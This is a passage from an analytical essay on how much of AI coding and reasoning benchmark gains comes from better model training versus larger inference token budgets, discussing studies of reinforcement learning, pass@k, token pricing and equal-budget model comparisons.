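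The tasks should be new to all the models, because a model that has memorized the answers will score well with any amount of inference compute and its curve will look flat. The DeepSWE benchmark (not the model DeepSWE-preview) meets several of the requirements. It has original tasks, a fixed scaffold and four trials per task for each configuration, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). The fixed scaffold makes models easier to compare, but the setup is less like the products people use. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) varies inference compute as well as the model, by comparing models across reasoning-effort settings on DeepSWE and other coding benchmarks. Because effort settings don't fix the number of tokens, such a comparison also needs a record of how many tokens each run used.

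That record has to include everything the system used, including failed attempts, subagents and any model that judged the candidates. Otherwise a company could raise a score by moving work from the main agent to helpers that nobody counts. For web-search agents, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, define the cost of a task as

total cost = token cost + Σ (calls to tool i × price per call of tool i).

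The token cost covers input, output and cached tokens at the provider's prices. METR would also include the cost of any experiments an agent runs, such as test runs of a program it is trying to speed up.

### Stated budgets and hidden limits

Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp with a cap on calls to each tool. When the cap was hidden, the agent answered 10.3% of the questions with a cap of 10, 10.5% with a cap of 30 and 12.6% with a cap of 100. When the scaffold displayed the remaining calls after every step, the agent answered 12.8% with a cap of 10.

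Some of that improvement came from spending more. The informed agent used more of its allowance and cost 6.8 cents per question, while the uninformed agent with the same cap cost 5.2 cents. But the uninformed agent with a cap of 30 cost 8.0 cents and still did worse, so knowing the budget must have helped as well. Without the display, the agent often stopped with calls left, and its scores levelled off. An evaluator could easily have mistaken that plateau for the limit of the model's ability.

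An agent that is told its budget may still be unable to plan around it. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) gave small Qwen3.5 models a stated budget on AppWorld, where agents complete requests by writing Python. The models struggled to finish within the budget until the researchers trained them with penalties for exceeding it. Budgeting is therefore partly a skill stored in the weights, and a gain from better budgeting should be attributed to the model.

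A strong model does not necessarily have this skill. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only about 0.35 between how capable agents were and how well they predicted their remaining costs. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents worked under a cap of 5 million tokens. Some improved substantially when the researchers let stopped runs continue, but the budget was not the main obstacle for most agents.

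Evaluators can plot score against inference budget by recording the score at several points during one long run, or by starting a separate run for each budget, which takes more compute. METR warns that the two methods are comparable only if an agent's behavior does not depend on what it expects to happen later. An agent with a week might begin by building test tools, and so have nothing to submit after an hour. METR recommends telling agents both the budget and the scoring rule, though it is unclear how much difference this makes in practice. Evaluators should also report how much of its budget each run used, since agents often finish below the cap.

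### Tokens of different sizes and prices

Equal token counts do not always mean equal amounts of text. Claude Opus 4.7 splits text differently from its predecessor, so the same input can take up to 1.35 times as many tokens, according to Anthropic. The price per token did not change, so the same text can cost up to 35% more. An evaluator who gives both models the same token budget may be limiting the newer one to less text.

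For code, the differences between companies seem to be smaller. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) reports that token counts for identical program code differ by a factor of 1.09 to 1.21, depending on the programming language. *OckBench* (2025) finds at most 10% variation for one model's complete outputs, and concludes that the much larger differences in token use between models come from how much they write. Errors of this size hardly matter when comparing budgets that differ tenfold, but they could account for most of the reduction if a new model is claimed to need 15% fewer tokens.

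A larger network does more arithmetic for each token, so a new model that is larger than the old one uses more inference compute for the same token budget. The cost of a token also depends on how busy the hardware is. In one calculation in *Token-as-a-Utility*, the cost of an output token fell by a factor of 22.5 as the number of requests sharing a chip rose from 1 to 70. Dollar figures reflect some of these differences, but a company can change its prices without changing its model. Reporting both tokens and dollars, using prices from a single date, lets readers see whether a conclusion depends on the unit.

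### Scores near 100%

Suppose extra compute raises an old model's success rate from 80% to 90% and a new model's from 90% to 96%. The old model gained 10 percentage points and the new one gained 6, so the interaction is −4 points. But the old model's failures fell by half and the new model's fell by 60%, so the new model gained more by that measure. For cases where reliability matters, METR suggests the "number of nines", −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It is 1 at a 90% success rate and 2 at 99%. On this scale, the interaction is about +0.1.

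Neither scale is correct for every purpose, so an analyst should check whether a conclusion holds on both. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) did this by repeating its Shapley split with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and got similar results.

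## Reasoning models: better training or longer thinking?

Outsiders have been able to test a few reasoning models alongside the models they seem to come from, and comparing such pairs is a good way to separate the gains from training and from inference compute. Ord's estimate that inference accounts for 63% to 92% of the gain comes from one such pair. Earlier in 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg used data on the same pair in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* and attributed about half of the gain to training. Both estimates concern mathematics and science, so the evidence on coding has to come mostly from companies that trained a new model on top of an existing one.

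### How reinforcement learning changes a model

Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, but it also tends to make answers longer. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 36-billion-parameter model on problems from programming competitions. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its program passed every test and 0 otherwise, and any attempt of more than 90,000 tokens counted as a failure. Length did not otherwise affect the reward, but the average attempt grew from about 20,000 tokens to more than 60,000 during training, and accuracy rose with the logarithm of the length.

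Training plausibly makes models think longer because an attempt passes more often if the model tries edge cases and goes back when it finds an error. Training reinforces the choices that lead to these checks, and the checks take tokens.

Training can improve a model's score and lengthen its responses by changing only a small share of its token choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics. Its score on 120 problems from the AIME, an American high-school competition, rose from 10.0% to 19.3%, and its average response doubled from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens. They then had the base model write the answers again, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. These substitutions, made at about 4% of the tokens, recovered 90.5% of the gain in score and raised the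 average length to 6,217 tokens.

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. Inserting such words by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later substitutions, so the trained model's advantage came partly from where it reconsidered.

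*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found opening words that matched the full effect of reinforcement learning in several cases, though none it tried worked for Llama-3.1-8B. Both studies applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained base model. Commercial models go through several stages of post-training, which may add abilities that opening words can't bring out.

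### Ord's calculation

If the same few choices make answers both longer and more accurate, an analyst who wants to separate the two effects needs the trained model's scores at several lengths. Ord took them from Epoch AI's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, which can run with extended thinking off or with thinking budgets of different sizes. For the model before reasoning training, he followed Ho and Berg in using the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The calculation has four steps:

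1. Plot each score against the average number of output tokens, with the tokens on a logarithmic scale. The points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet lie close to a straight line.
2. Read off the height of the line at the older model's token count. This estimates what Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score if it wrote no more than the older model.
3. Subtract the older model's actual score. Ord calls the difference the "RL boost".
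4. Attribute the rest of the gain, from that point up to the longest reasoning, to inference compute.

The calculation thus changes the model first and the token budget second. Ord applied it to three tests:

| Test | Gain from training at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
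| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition exams) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers. The line therefore rises about 28 / log₁₀ 30 ≈ 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens.

Ord points out that a straight line can't be right near 0% or 100%, which matters most for the 92% on the mock AIME. An S-shaped curve attributes more of the gain there to training, but still much less than to longer reasoning. He also considers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have had a better pretrained base than the older Claude, in which case part of the small boost would come from the base and even less from reinforcement learning. That would support his claim about reinforcement learning, but the weights as a whole would still account for 6 points on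 MATH at equal length, whichever stage of training produced them.

The calculation covers one company and one step between models. Ord thought it more important to learn whether the line moves up or becomes steeper between generations of reasoning models, when a lab does ten times as much reinforcement learning. He saw signs on the leaderboard of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, that the slope usually stays the same. But he could not measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone, because public models from different generations also differ in other ways.

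### How the same pair gave an even split

Ho and Berg instead measured the gain as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for a family of models. From this curve, they estimated how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model, then divided that by the compute used for the reasoning model's presumed predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, the step from GPT-4o to o1 was equivalent to using about nine times the pretraining compute. For the two Claude models, the central estimate was about ten times, within a range from 1 to 100.

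With extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet already showed about half of this improvement, so Ho and Berg credited half to the training and half to the extra thinking. They acknowledged that the half they assigned to training includes some longer reasoning, because even with thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor.

On Ord's line for MATH, doubling the tokens adds about 6 points (19 × log₁₀ 2). If Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off wrote twice as much as the older model, length would account for about half of its lead of about 12 points. But even before this correction, that lead is about a third of the total gain of 34 points, so the correction does not explain the whole disagreement. The rest probably comes from the units, since a given number of points corresponds to different amounts of pretraining compute on different parts of the S-shaped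 curve.

Turning thinking off also gives an unreliable baseline for other models. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports that models often reason in writing even when asked only for the final answer. On a test of school mathematics, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did so 41% of the time, a smaller Llama 27%, and the largest Mistral model never. For models that reason unprompted, the comparison understates the gain from reasoning. Evaluators can force a direct answer by starting the reply themselves and cutting it short, but this can change how some models answer. They can avoid relying on the setting's name by counting the tokens, as Ord did.

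### Gains that need both training and tokens

Neither estimate includes a test of the older Claude with 30 times as many tokens. If the older model would have gained nothing from them, an analyst who added the tokens before changing the training would credit training with all 34 points on MATH. Ord's 82% is the right figure for a company that already has the reasoning model and wants to know what it gains by paying for long answers, but it doesn't measure how well the older model would do with the same spending.

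The choice of models adds further uncertainty. Ho and Berg based their assumption on Anthropic's description of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet", which doesn't specify what was upgraded. A commenter on Ord's follow-up essay objected that public comparisons mix changes in the base model, the post-training and the test settings, and argued that a general conclusion would need fixed budgets and several model generations.

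It's also risky to apply the percentages to coding. On a mathematics problem, the extra tokens are the model's own reasoning. A coding agent also uses tokens to run programs and read files, which gives it information it couldn't get by thinking for longer. Ho and Berg expected large gains from reasoning in both programming and mathematics, because their answers are easy to check. But even if the gains were the same size, the split between better weights and more tokens could differ.

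### Coding models from the same starting point

In their programming experiment, Zhang, Guo and colleagues trained one version of the model only to write solutions. They trained another to judge about 160,000 existing solutions as correct or incorrect before giving it the same training in writing them. When both versions used about 70,000 tokens per attempt, the first solved about 33% of 456 hard competition problems and the second about 38%. Both started from the same pretrained base model, so the 5-point gain comes from better post-training.

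Each successive point on their line of accuracy against length comes from a later stage of training, whereas Ord's points all come from the same weights with different thinking budgets. The slope of their line therefore combines the effect of longer reasoning with that of better weights. Training a model to use long answers also takes a lot of compute. At an average of 100,000 tokens per attempt, one training step took about four hours on 256 Nvidia A100 chips.

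The largest gain on agentic coding comes from Cursor, which sells an AI code editor. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It continued pretraining the model on mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The model's score on CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor engineers' own work, rose from 36.0% to 61.3%.

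Some of that gain may reflect a better fit between the model and the test. Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same scaffold it used for the evaluation, on tasks chosen to resemble its users' requests. On the public benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7% and Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's scaffold. But Kimi K2.5's developers report 73.0% in their own scaffold, which would leave a gain of less than one percentage point. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2's 61.7% was well above Kimi K2.5's score in either setup (47.3% and 50.8%).

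Cursor also tested whether the extra pretraining mattered by giving a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining earned more reward during reinforcement learning. Better pretraining therefore made the later training more productive, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain the 25-point gain on CursorBench.

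SWE-2, which Cognition released in September 2026, offers a comparison without that extra stage. Cognition trained it from Kimi K3, a successor to Kimi K2.5 with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time according to *Kimi K3* (2026). Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives these scores, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for comparison:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain | GPT-6 Astra |
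|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 points | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 4.5 points | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 5.8 points | 57.9% |

Kimi K3 had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning for coding agents, so the gains show only what another round added, not how much reinforcement learning contributed in total. The extra round still left SWE-2 far behind the leading models on the hardest benchmark. It scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 30.6 points lower on Terminal-Bench 4.

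Cognition designed the training to improve the model at every effort level in one run. Each attempt earned a reward of

R = S − λₑC,

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λₑ is the penalty for cost at effort level e. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per dollar. Another dollar of work then pays off only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. A higher penalty teaches the model to stop sooner, which suits a lower effort setting.

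Cognition set the penalty at each effort level to match the slope of Kimi K3's curve of score against cost at that level. At this point on the curve, a little more work raises the expected success by exactly as much as the penalty takes away. The model therefore can't increase its reward just by working longer or stopping earlier, as it could if the penalty were too low or too high. It has to solve more tasks at the same cost or the same tasks at a lower cost.

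According to Cognition, the whole curve of score against spending moved up. A gain that appears at every level of spending can't come from higher spending, so it must come from the weights. If the curve moved straight up without changing shape, the new weights add the same number of points at any budget, and the split between weights and spending doesn't depend on which is counted first. That would be very different from the step between the two Claude models. Kimi K3 could already use long reasoning, so further training could improve it without relying on longer answers.

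These results come from the developer, and FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark. The table also doesn't compare the models at matched budgets, so SWE-2 and Kimi K3 may have spent different amounts per task.

Cognition's comparison with its previous model, SWE-1.7, shows larger savings. SWE-2 at medium effort scored higher on FrontierCode at 81% lower cost. It also began changing code much sooner, since the median run took 18 steps to reach a substantive edit, while SWE-1.7 needed 48. But SWE-1.7 came from a base model about a third the size of SWE-2's, so some of the improvement may be due to pretraining.

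### New ability, or old ability made usable

Reinforcement learning could teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it could make the model more likely to find solutions it already had a small chance of finding. Either change raises pass@1. Inference compute could replace the training only in the second case, where enough attempts and a good selector might let the older model find and pick out the same solutions.

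Researchers try to distinguish the effects of better training from those of longer thinking by giving a model many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of solving it at least once in k attempts. Within 256 attempts, it succeeds 92% of the time if p = 1%, but only 2.5% of the time if p = 0.01%.

The dispute began with a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that reinforcement learning often raised pass@1 but did not expand, and sometimes narrowed, the set of problems a model could solve in many attempts. One reason to expect this is that if every attempt at a problem fails, none earns a reward, and the model has nothing to learn from.

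*From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when it compared a 7-billion-parameter base model with its trained version on 500 mathematics problems, using 24 sampling methods. With up to four attempts per problem, the base model did not match the trained model's coverage under any method. With eight attempts it matched or beat that coverage under 2 of the methods, and with 16 attempts under 13. The paper concludes that much of the gain from this kind of training is in efficiency, because the trained model needs fewer attempts.

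But the published curves are weaker evidence than they look. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) retested nine public models trained with reinforcement learning, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Yang required statistical support for both the trained model's lead with few attempts and the base model's lead with many. Only one of the nine met this standard, narrowly, and none did after correcting for multiple tests.

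Token limits distorted the comparisons, because an answer cut off at the limit counts as wrong. On one set of 1,000 mathematics problems, the trained model DeepScaleR-1.5B led its starting model by 19.1 points on single attempts with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer. That limit cut off 30.6% of the starting model's answers and 12.2% of the trained model's. Raising the limit to 32,000 tokens reduced the lead to 7.6 points. At the higher limit, the starting model also overtook the trained one when both had enough attempts.

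The token limit could also reverse the result on code. With 8,000 tokens per answer, DeepScaleR and another trained model, ProRL, beat their starting model on 542 short programming problems. With 2,000 tokens, both did worse than the starting model at every number of attempts up to 64. They hit the lower limit in 61% to 82% of their answers, while the starting model hit it in half. Comparing models at the same token budget can therefore hide a better model's advantage if the budget is too small for it to finish its answers.

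Yang then removed most of the cut-offs by allowing 32,000 tokens on 1,060 new mathematics problems. The starting model overtook two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. For two 7-billion-parameter models, Yang found no statistically supported overtaking within 128 attempts. The effect of training also varied widely between equally difficult problems. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL, solved one of them 105 times but never solved the other, because it had converged on a wrong answer. On average, training improved results on the hard problems, and the losses came from a small minority of problems like the second one.

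The evidence from programming looks more favorable to the view that training adds new ability. Zhang, Guo and colleagues gave their models up to 256 attempts per competition problem. At least one attempt succeeded on about 73% of the problems after full reinforcement learning, compared with 57% to 59% at two earlier stages of post-training. The fully trained model also led at every total token budget, so its longer answers don't explain the difference. Earlier training in judging solutions had raised the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) from about 20% to 26%, but barely changed the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Cursor also reports that both the average score and the best score from several attempts rose while it trained Composer 2.

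A lead at 256 attempts might disappear with more attempts. In Yang's own training runs on mathematics, the base model overtook the trained ones only at around 200 attempts, and stayed ahead up to 4,096. But few users could make hundreds of attempts at a long coding task, so a lead of 14 points or more at 256 would matter in practice even if it eventually disappeared.

Tools may be one reason for the difference between mathematics and coding. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of times an agent could interact with its environment. The trained agent's lead over the base model grew as the number of attempts increased. When a task requires several actions, each depending on the result of the last, an agent may almost never find the right sequence by chance, however many attempts it gets.

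The choice of training problems also matters. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) pretrained a model only on problems with 2 to 10 operations, so that its prior exposure was known exactly. The paper then applied reinforcement learning to problems in four ranges of difficulty, and the model learned to combine its skills in new ways under only some conditions. Given 128 attempts, the base model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, which gives reinforcement learning a few successes to build on, but it solved almost none with 15 to 20.

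## Old and new models compared at equal token budgets

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The newer models kept their lead even when the older ones could use just as many tokens, so extra tokens alone don't explain it. On Terminal-Bench, the newer models solved many tasks that the older ones could not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the difference was smaller and came mostly from solving the same tasks more consistently.

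### Six models in one scaffold

The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each worked on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 86 from Terminal-Bench 2.0, using a command line and Python in a simple loop of tool calls. For comparison, the models also attempted 12 FrontierMath problems (expert-level mathematics), 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge in many fields) and 100 from HealthBench (medicine).

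A run could use up to 10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. These limits include both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. Because the model rereads its context on every call, 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro use about 16 million tokens. Whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with the model's own summary of them.

The models could also submit up to 999 answers in one run. After each submission, the model received a prompt to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. A separate model ended the run if it judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent. Every model attempted every task ten times. In five of the runs, it received oracle feedback on whether each submission was correct. In the other five, it received only confirmation that the scaffold had saved its answer.

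A task counted as solved once any submission was correct. The researchers could therefore plot score against tokens for each set of long runs, and the curve could never fall. Like coverage, this scoring rule favors extra compute.

All six models ran at high reasoning effort, with up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call, so the newer models' lead can't come from a higher effort setting. But the low-budget end of each curve shows only the early stages of a high-effort run, and a model at a lower effort setting might have done better with so few tokens.

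### The small gain from a larger budget

Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for the limits used on these benchmarks, 42 gave no token limit. They had to estimate what a typical coding budget was. SWE-Bench Pro evaluations allow 50 to 250 turns, and Terminal-Bench allows between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, depending on the task. The researchers looked up how many tokens their own runs had used by those points, then measured how much scores rose between the top of the typical range and their own cap:

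| Benchmark | Top of typical range | Cap in the study | Increase in budget | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 points | about 1 point |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 points | about 9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 points | about 12 points |

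The gain on Terminal-Bench is much smaller than the one on FrontierMath, but it came from a budget increase of only 37%. The last column, calculated from the others, shows that a tenfold increase would add about 9 points at the same rate. This estimate is rough because it extends a short stretch of the curve and the gains varied widely between models. Still, all six models were improving by more than 1 point per tenfold increase when they reached the cap.

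Measuring from the top of the range also makes the gain look small. The range for Terminal-Bench starts at about 0.9 million tokens, and Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to 1 million per task when testing it. A limit that low could lower the score by much more than 1.3 points.

On SWE-Bench Pro the curve is nearly flat, but few runs came near the token cap. Without feedback, 92% of runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and 8% used up their tokens. With oracle feedback, 69% ended in a correct answer, 31% in repetition and 0.3% at the cap. Most of the extra 14 million tokens therefore went unused. A scaffold that pushed the models toward new approaches might have made better use of them.

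### What a few more submissions added

Extra compute helped much more at an earlier stage, when the models revisited an answer they had already submitted. On average, their first submissions solved about 53% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and later submissions raised this by 14.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, they added 10.4 points to a starting score of about 55%. Leaderboards usually allow only one submission, so their scores don't include this gain.

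On SWE-Bench Pro, the models made 90% of their gain within three submissions with feedback and four without. Because this gain came so early, it doesn't show up when the budget increases from 16 to 30 million tokens. On Terminal-Bench, the models needed five submissions with feedback and 14 without to reach the same point.

Oracle feedback accounted for only part of the improvement. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. On Terminal-Bench, it added 12.4 points with feedback and 8.4 without it, but in a regression, feedback had no significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded.

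The scoring rule could still have inflated the gains in the runs without feedback, since a model might find the right answer and then abandon it. The researchers therefore scored these runs again by a single submission. Scores fell on most benchmarks, but on SWE-Bench Pro the models tended to keep a correct patch once they had one, so judging them by their final answer did not lower their scores. On that benchmark, an ordinary user could get the 12.7-point gain by asking a model to reconsider its work a few times.

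Resubmission doesn't seem to explain why newer models score higher. It helped old and new models about equally on SWE-Bench Pro and helped newer ones slightly less on Terminal-Bench. Oracle feedback also increased newer models' chances of success on SWE-Bench Pro less than older models', possibly because newer models were better at recognizing their own mistakes. With only six models, these are weak trends.

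### Reach, efficiency and reliability

McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement from one model generation to the next into three components. Reach is the share of tasks that a model can solve in at least two separate runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Efficiency is how few output tokens the model needs to solve the tasks within its reach. Reliability is the share of its runs on those tasks that succeed.

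For each benchmark, they estimated how these quantities change with a model's release date. The equation for reach is

P(task within reach) = α + βg + γe + δge.

Here g is the release date, scaled so that the oldest and newest models are 1 apart, and e is how easy the task is, judged by how often the other models solve it. Both are centered on their averages, so β is the estimated difference between the oldest and newest model on a task of average difficulty. The equations for reliability and efficiency are similar, with efficiency on a logarithmic scale. The table shows β for the two coding benchmarks:

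| | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | +0.248 (25 percentage points) | +0.035 (3.5 percentage points) |
| Efficiency (log₁₀ of output tokens) | −0.174 (33% fewer tokens) | −0.092 (19% fewer tokens) |
| Reliability | +0.146 (15 percentage points) | +0.102 (10 percentage points) |

With every model under the same token cap, the newer models solved more tasks, succeeded more often and wrote less. All six numbers would be close to zero if larger budgets were the whole reason for the newer models' higher scores. If newer models had instead learned to use more of the same allowance, reach and reliability could still have risen, but each solved task would have taken more tokens, making the efficiency coefficient positive.

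Newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, so the efficiency figures could mislead. To check this, the researchers kept only the tasks that all six models could solve. The savings became slightly larger, at 39% on Terminal-Bench and 22% on SWE-Bench Pro. These percentages cover only output tokens in successful runs. On tasks that only the newer models can solve, working for longer may still explain part of their success.

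Terminal-Bench gives the clearest evidence of new ability. Reach improved more on harder tasks (δ = −0.383). For a task that other models solve 50 percentage points less often than average, the equation predicts a gain of 0.248 + 0.5 × 0.383, or about 44 percentage points, compared with 25 for a task of average difficulty.

SWE-Bench Pro had little room for a similar gain. All six models could already solve 71 of the 100 tasks, and OpenAI has estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The low figure for reach may therefore be due more to a shortage of solvable tasks than to a lack of progress.

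More of the improvement on SWE-Bench Pro came from reliability, which inference compute can sometimes replace. A model that solves a task in half its runs will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 97% of the time. If a good selector picks the right attempt, an older model could make up much of a difference in reliability. A difference in reach would be harder to make up, since five attempts add little when each one almost always fails.

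Capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string, leave more room for improvement than either coding benchmark. The Institute had already run ten models on 71 of these challenges with up to 50 million tokens each, and all ten were still improving at that limit. From the oldest model to the newest, reach rose by 49 percentage points and reliability by 22. On the 27 challenges that every model could solve, the newest model needed about 60% fewer output tokens. These challenges are closer to coding than mathematics is, but the Institute collected the results outside the main experiment.

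### One long run or ten short ones

If a newer model's lead grows with the token budget, that suggests better weights and more compute interact. This happens on Terminal-Bench when models spend their tokens in one continuous run. Among the 15 pairs formed by the six models, the newer model scored higher at the 10-million-token cap in 14, and in 12 it also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once it had begun to solve tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the newer model gained more from added tokens in only 9 of 15 pairs, hardly more than expected by chance.

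Newer models also tended to start solving tasks at a lower budget. In 11 of the 15 pairs on Terminal-Bench, the newer model needed fewer tokens to score above 5%. The better weights therefore helped at both low and high budgets, and a test at a single budget would miss part of the difference.

The researchers then used the same runs to estimate the effect of dividing a model's budget among several independent attempts. They compared one attempt with the full budget to ten attempts with a tenth of it each, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On average, ten attempts raised the score from 65.7% to 72.0% on Terminal-Bench and from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, where a model needs no tools and can finish an answer quickly, the score rose from 41.7% to 60.6%.

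On coding tasks, splitting the token budget across several attempts helped only when the total was large. Ten attempts began to outperform a single one at a total of between 5 and 10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench, and between 23 and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. With smaller budgets, each attempt had too few tokens to explore the code, make a change and test it.

Older models gained more from splitting the token budget into several short attempts. On Terminal-Bench, the newer model gained less in about 13 of the 15 pairs, and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. When Anthropic tested two Sonnet models in 2025, parallel attempts also raised the older model's score by more.

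Extra compute can therefore widen or narrow the newer models' lead, depending on how a system uses its tokens. On Terminal-Bench, long runs widened the lead and parallel attempts narrowed it. Part of the narrowing may have occurred because the newer models had already solved more tasks in a single run, leaving fewer for additional attempts to solve. An estimate of how much of a gain comes from the model also has to specify how the extra compute was used.

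### Which training produced the lead

Comparing models at equal token budgets separates the effect of the released weights from the effect of inference compute, but it can't show whether pretraining or post-training improved the weights. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so post-training probably produced much of the gain up to GPT-5.2. There is no comparable evidence for the three Opus models.

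The question is harder to answer for recent releases. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to both kinds of training, so testing it at the same token budget as GPT-5.4 would measure their combined effect.

### Scores and costs for GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2

The newest model in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment dates from March 2026. For later models, most of the evidence comes from the companies that made them, which increasingly publish costs alongside scores. These figures are most informative when a new model scores higher than an old one for less money. If spending more wouldn't have lowered the new model's score, it would have done at least as well at the old model's budget, so better weights and any scaffold changes explain the whole gain.

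The table shows four comparisons between OpenAI models. The Coding Agent Index is a combined score from Artificial Analysis. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Agents' Last Exam covers professional work with many steps.

| Newer and older model | Test | Gain | Cost or tokens of the newer model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding Agent Index, both at max effort | 2 points | About the same cost | Willison |
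| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | ExploitGym | 12.1 points | Substantially fewer output tokens | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 9 points | Less than a third of the cost | Newsroom America |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra | Agents' Last Exam | 5.2 points | Less than a third of the cost | Newsroom America |

All four comparisons support the better-model explanation, though only the Coding Agent Index measures general coding. The two models are 2 points apart on that index and 20.6 points apart on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where each ran at its best effort setting. The tests differ too much to attribute the difference between these gaps to token use.

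Models that cost the same to run can also use different numbers of tokens. According to Willison, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, while GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50. If both models used a similar mix of input and output tokens, Astra used about 40% as many tokens as Sol on the index. Astra's lead might therefore be larger than 2 points at equal token counts.

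If a task on GPT-6.2 Astra costs exactly a third as much as before, lower prices explain only part of the drop, and the model must also be using fewer tokens. OpenAI cut the price of input and output tokens by 20%, and the price of cached input (text the model has already processed) by 60%. The model would be using 58% fewer tokens if output made up the whole cost, and 17% fewer if cached input did. Long coding runs involve a lot of both, so the saving in tokens probably lies between these figures.

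The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol nearly matched Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost, mostly because its tokens are cheaper. Each kind of token costs a quarter as much for Sol as for Astra, so Sol used about 80% as many tokens.

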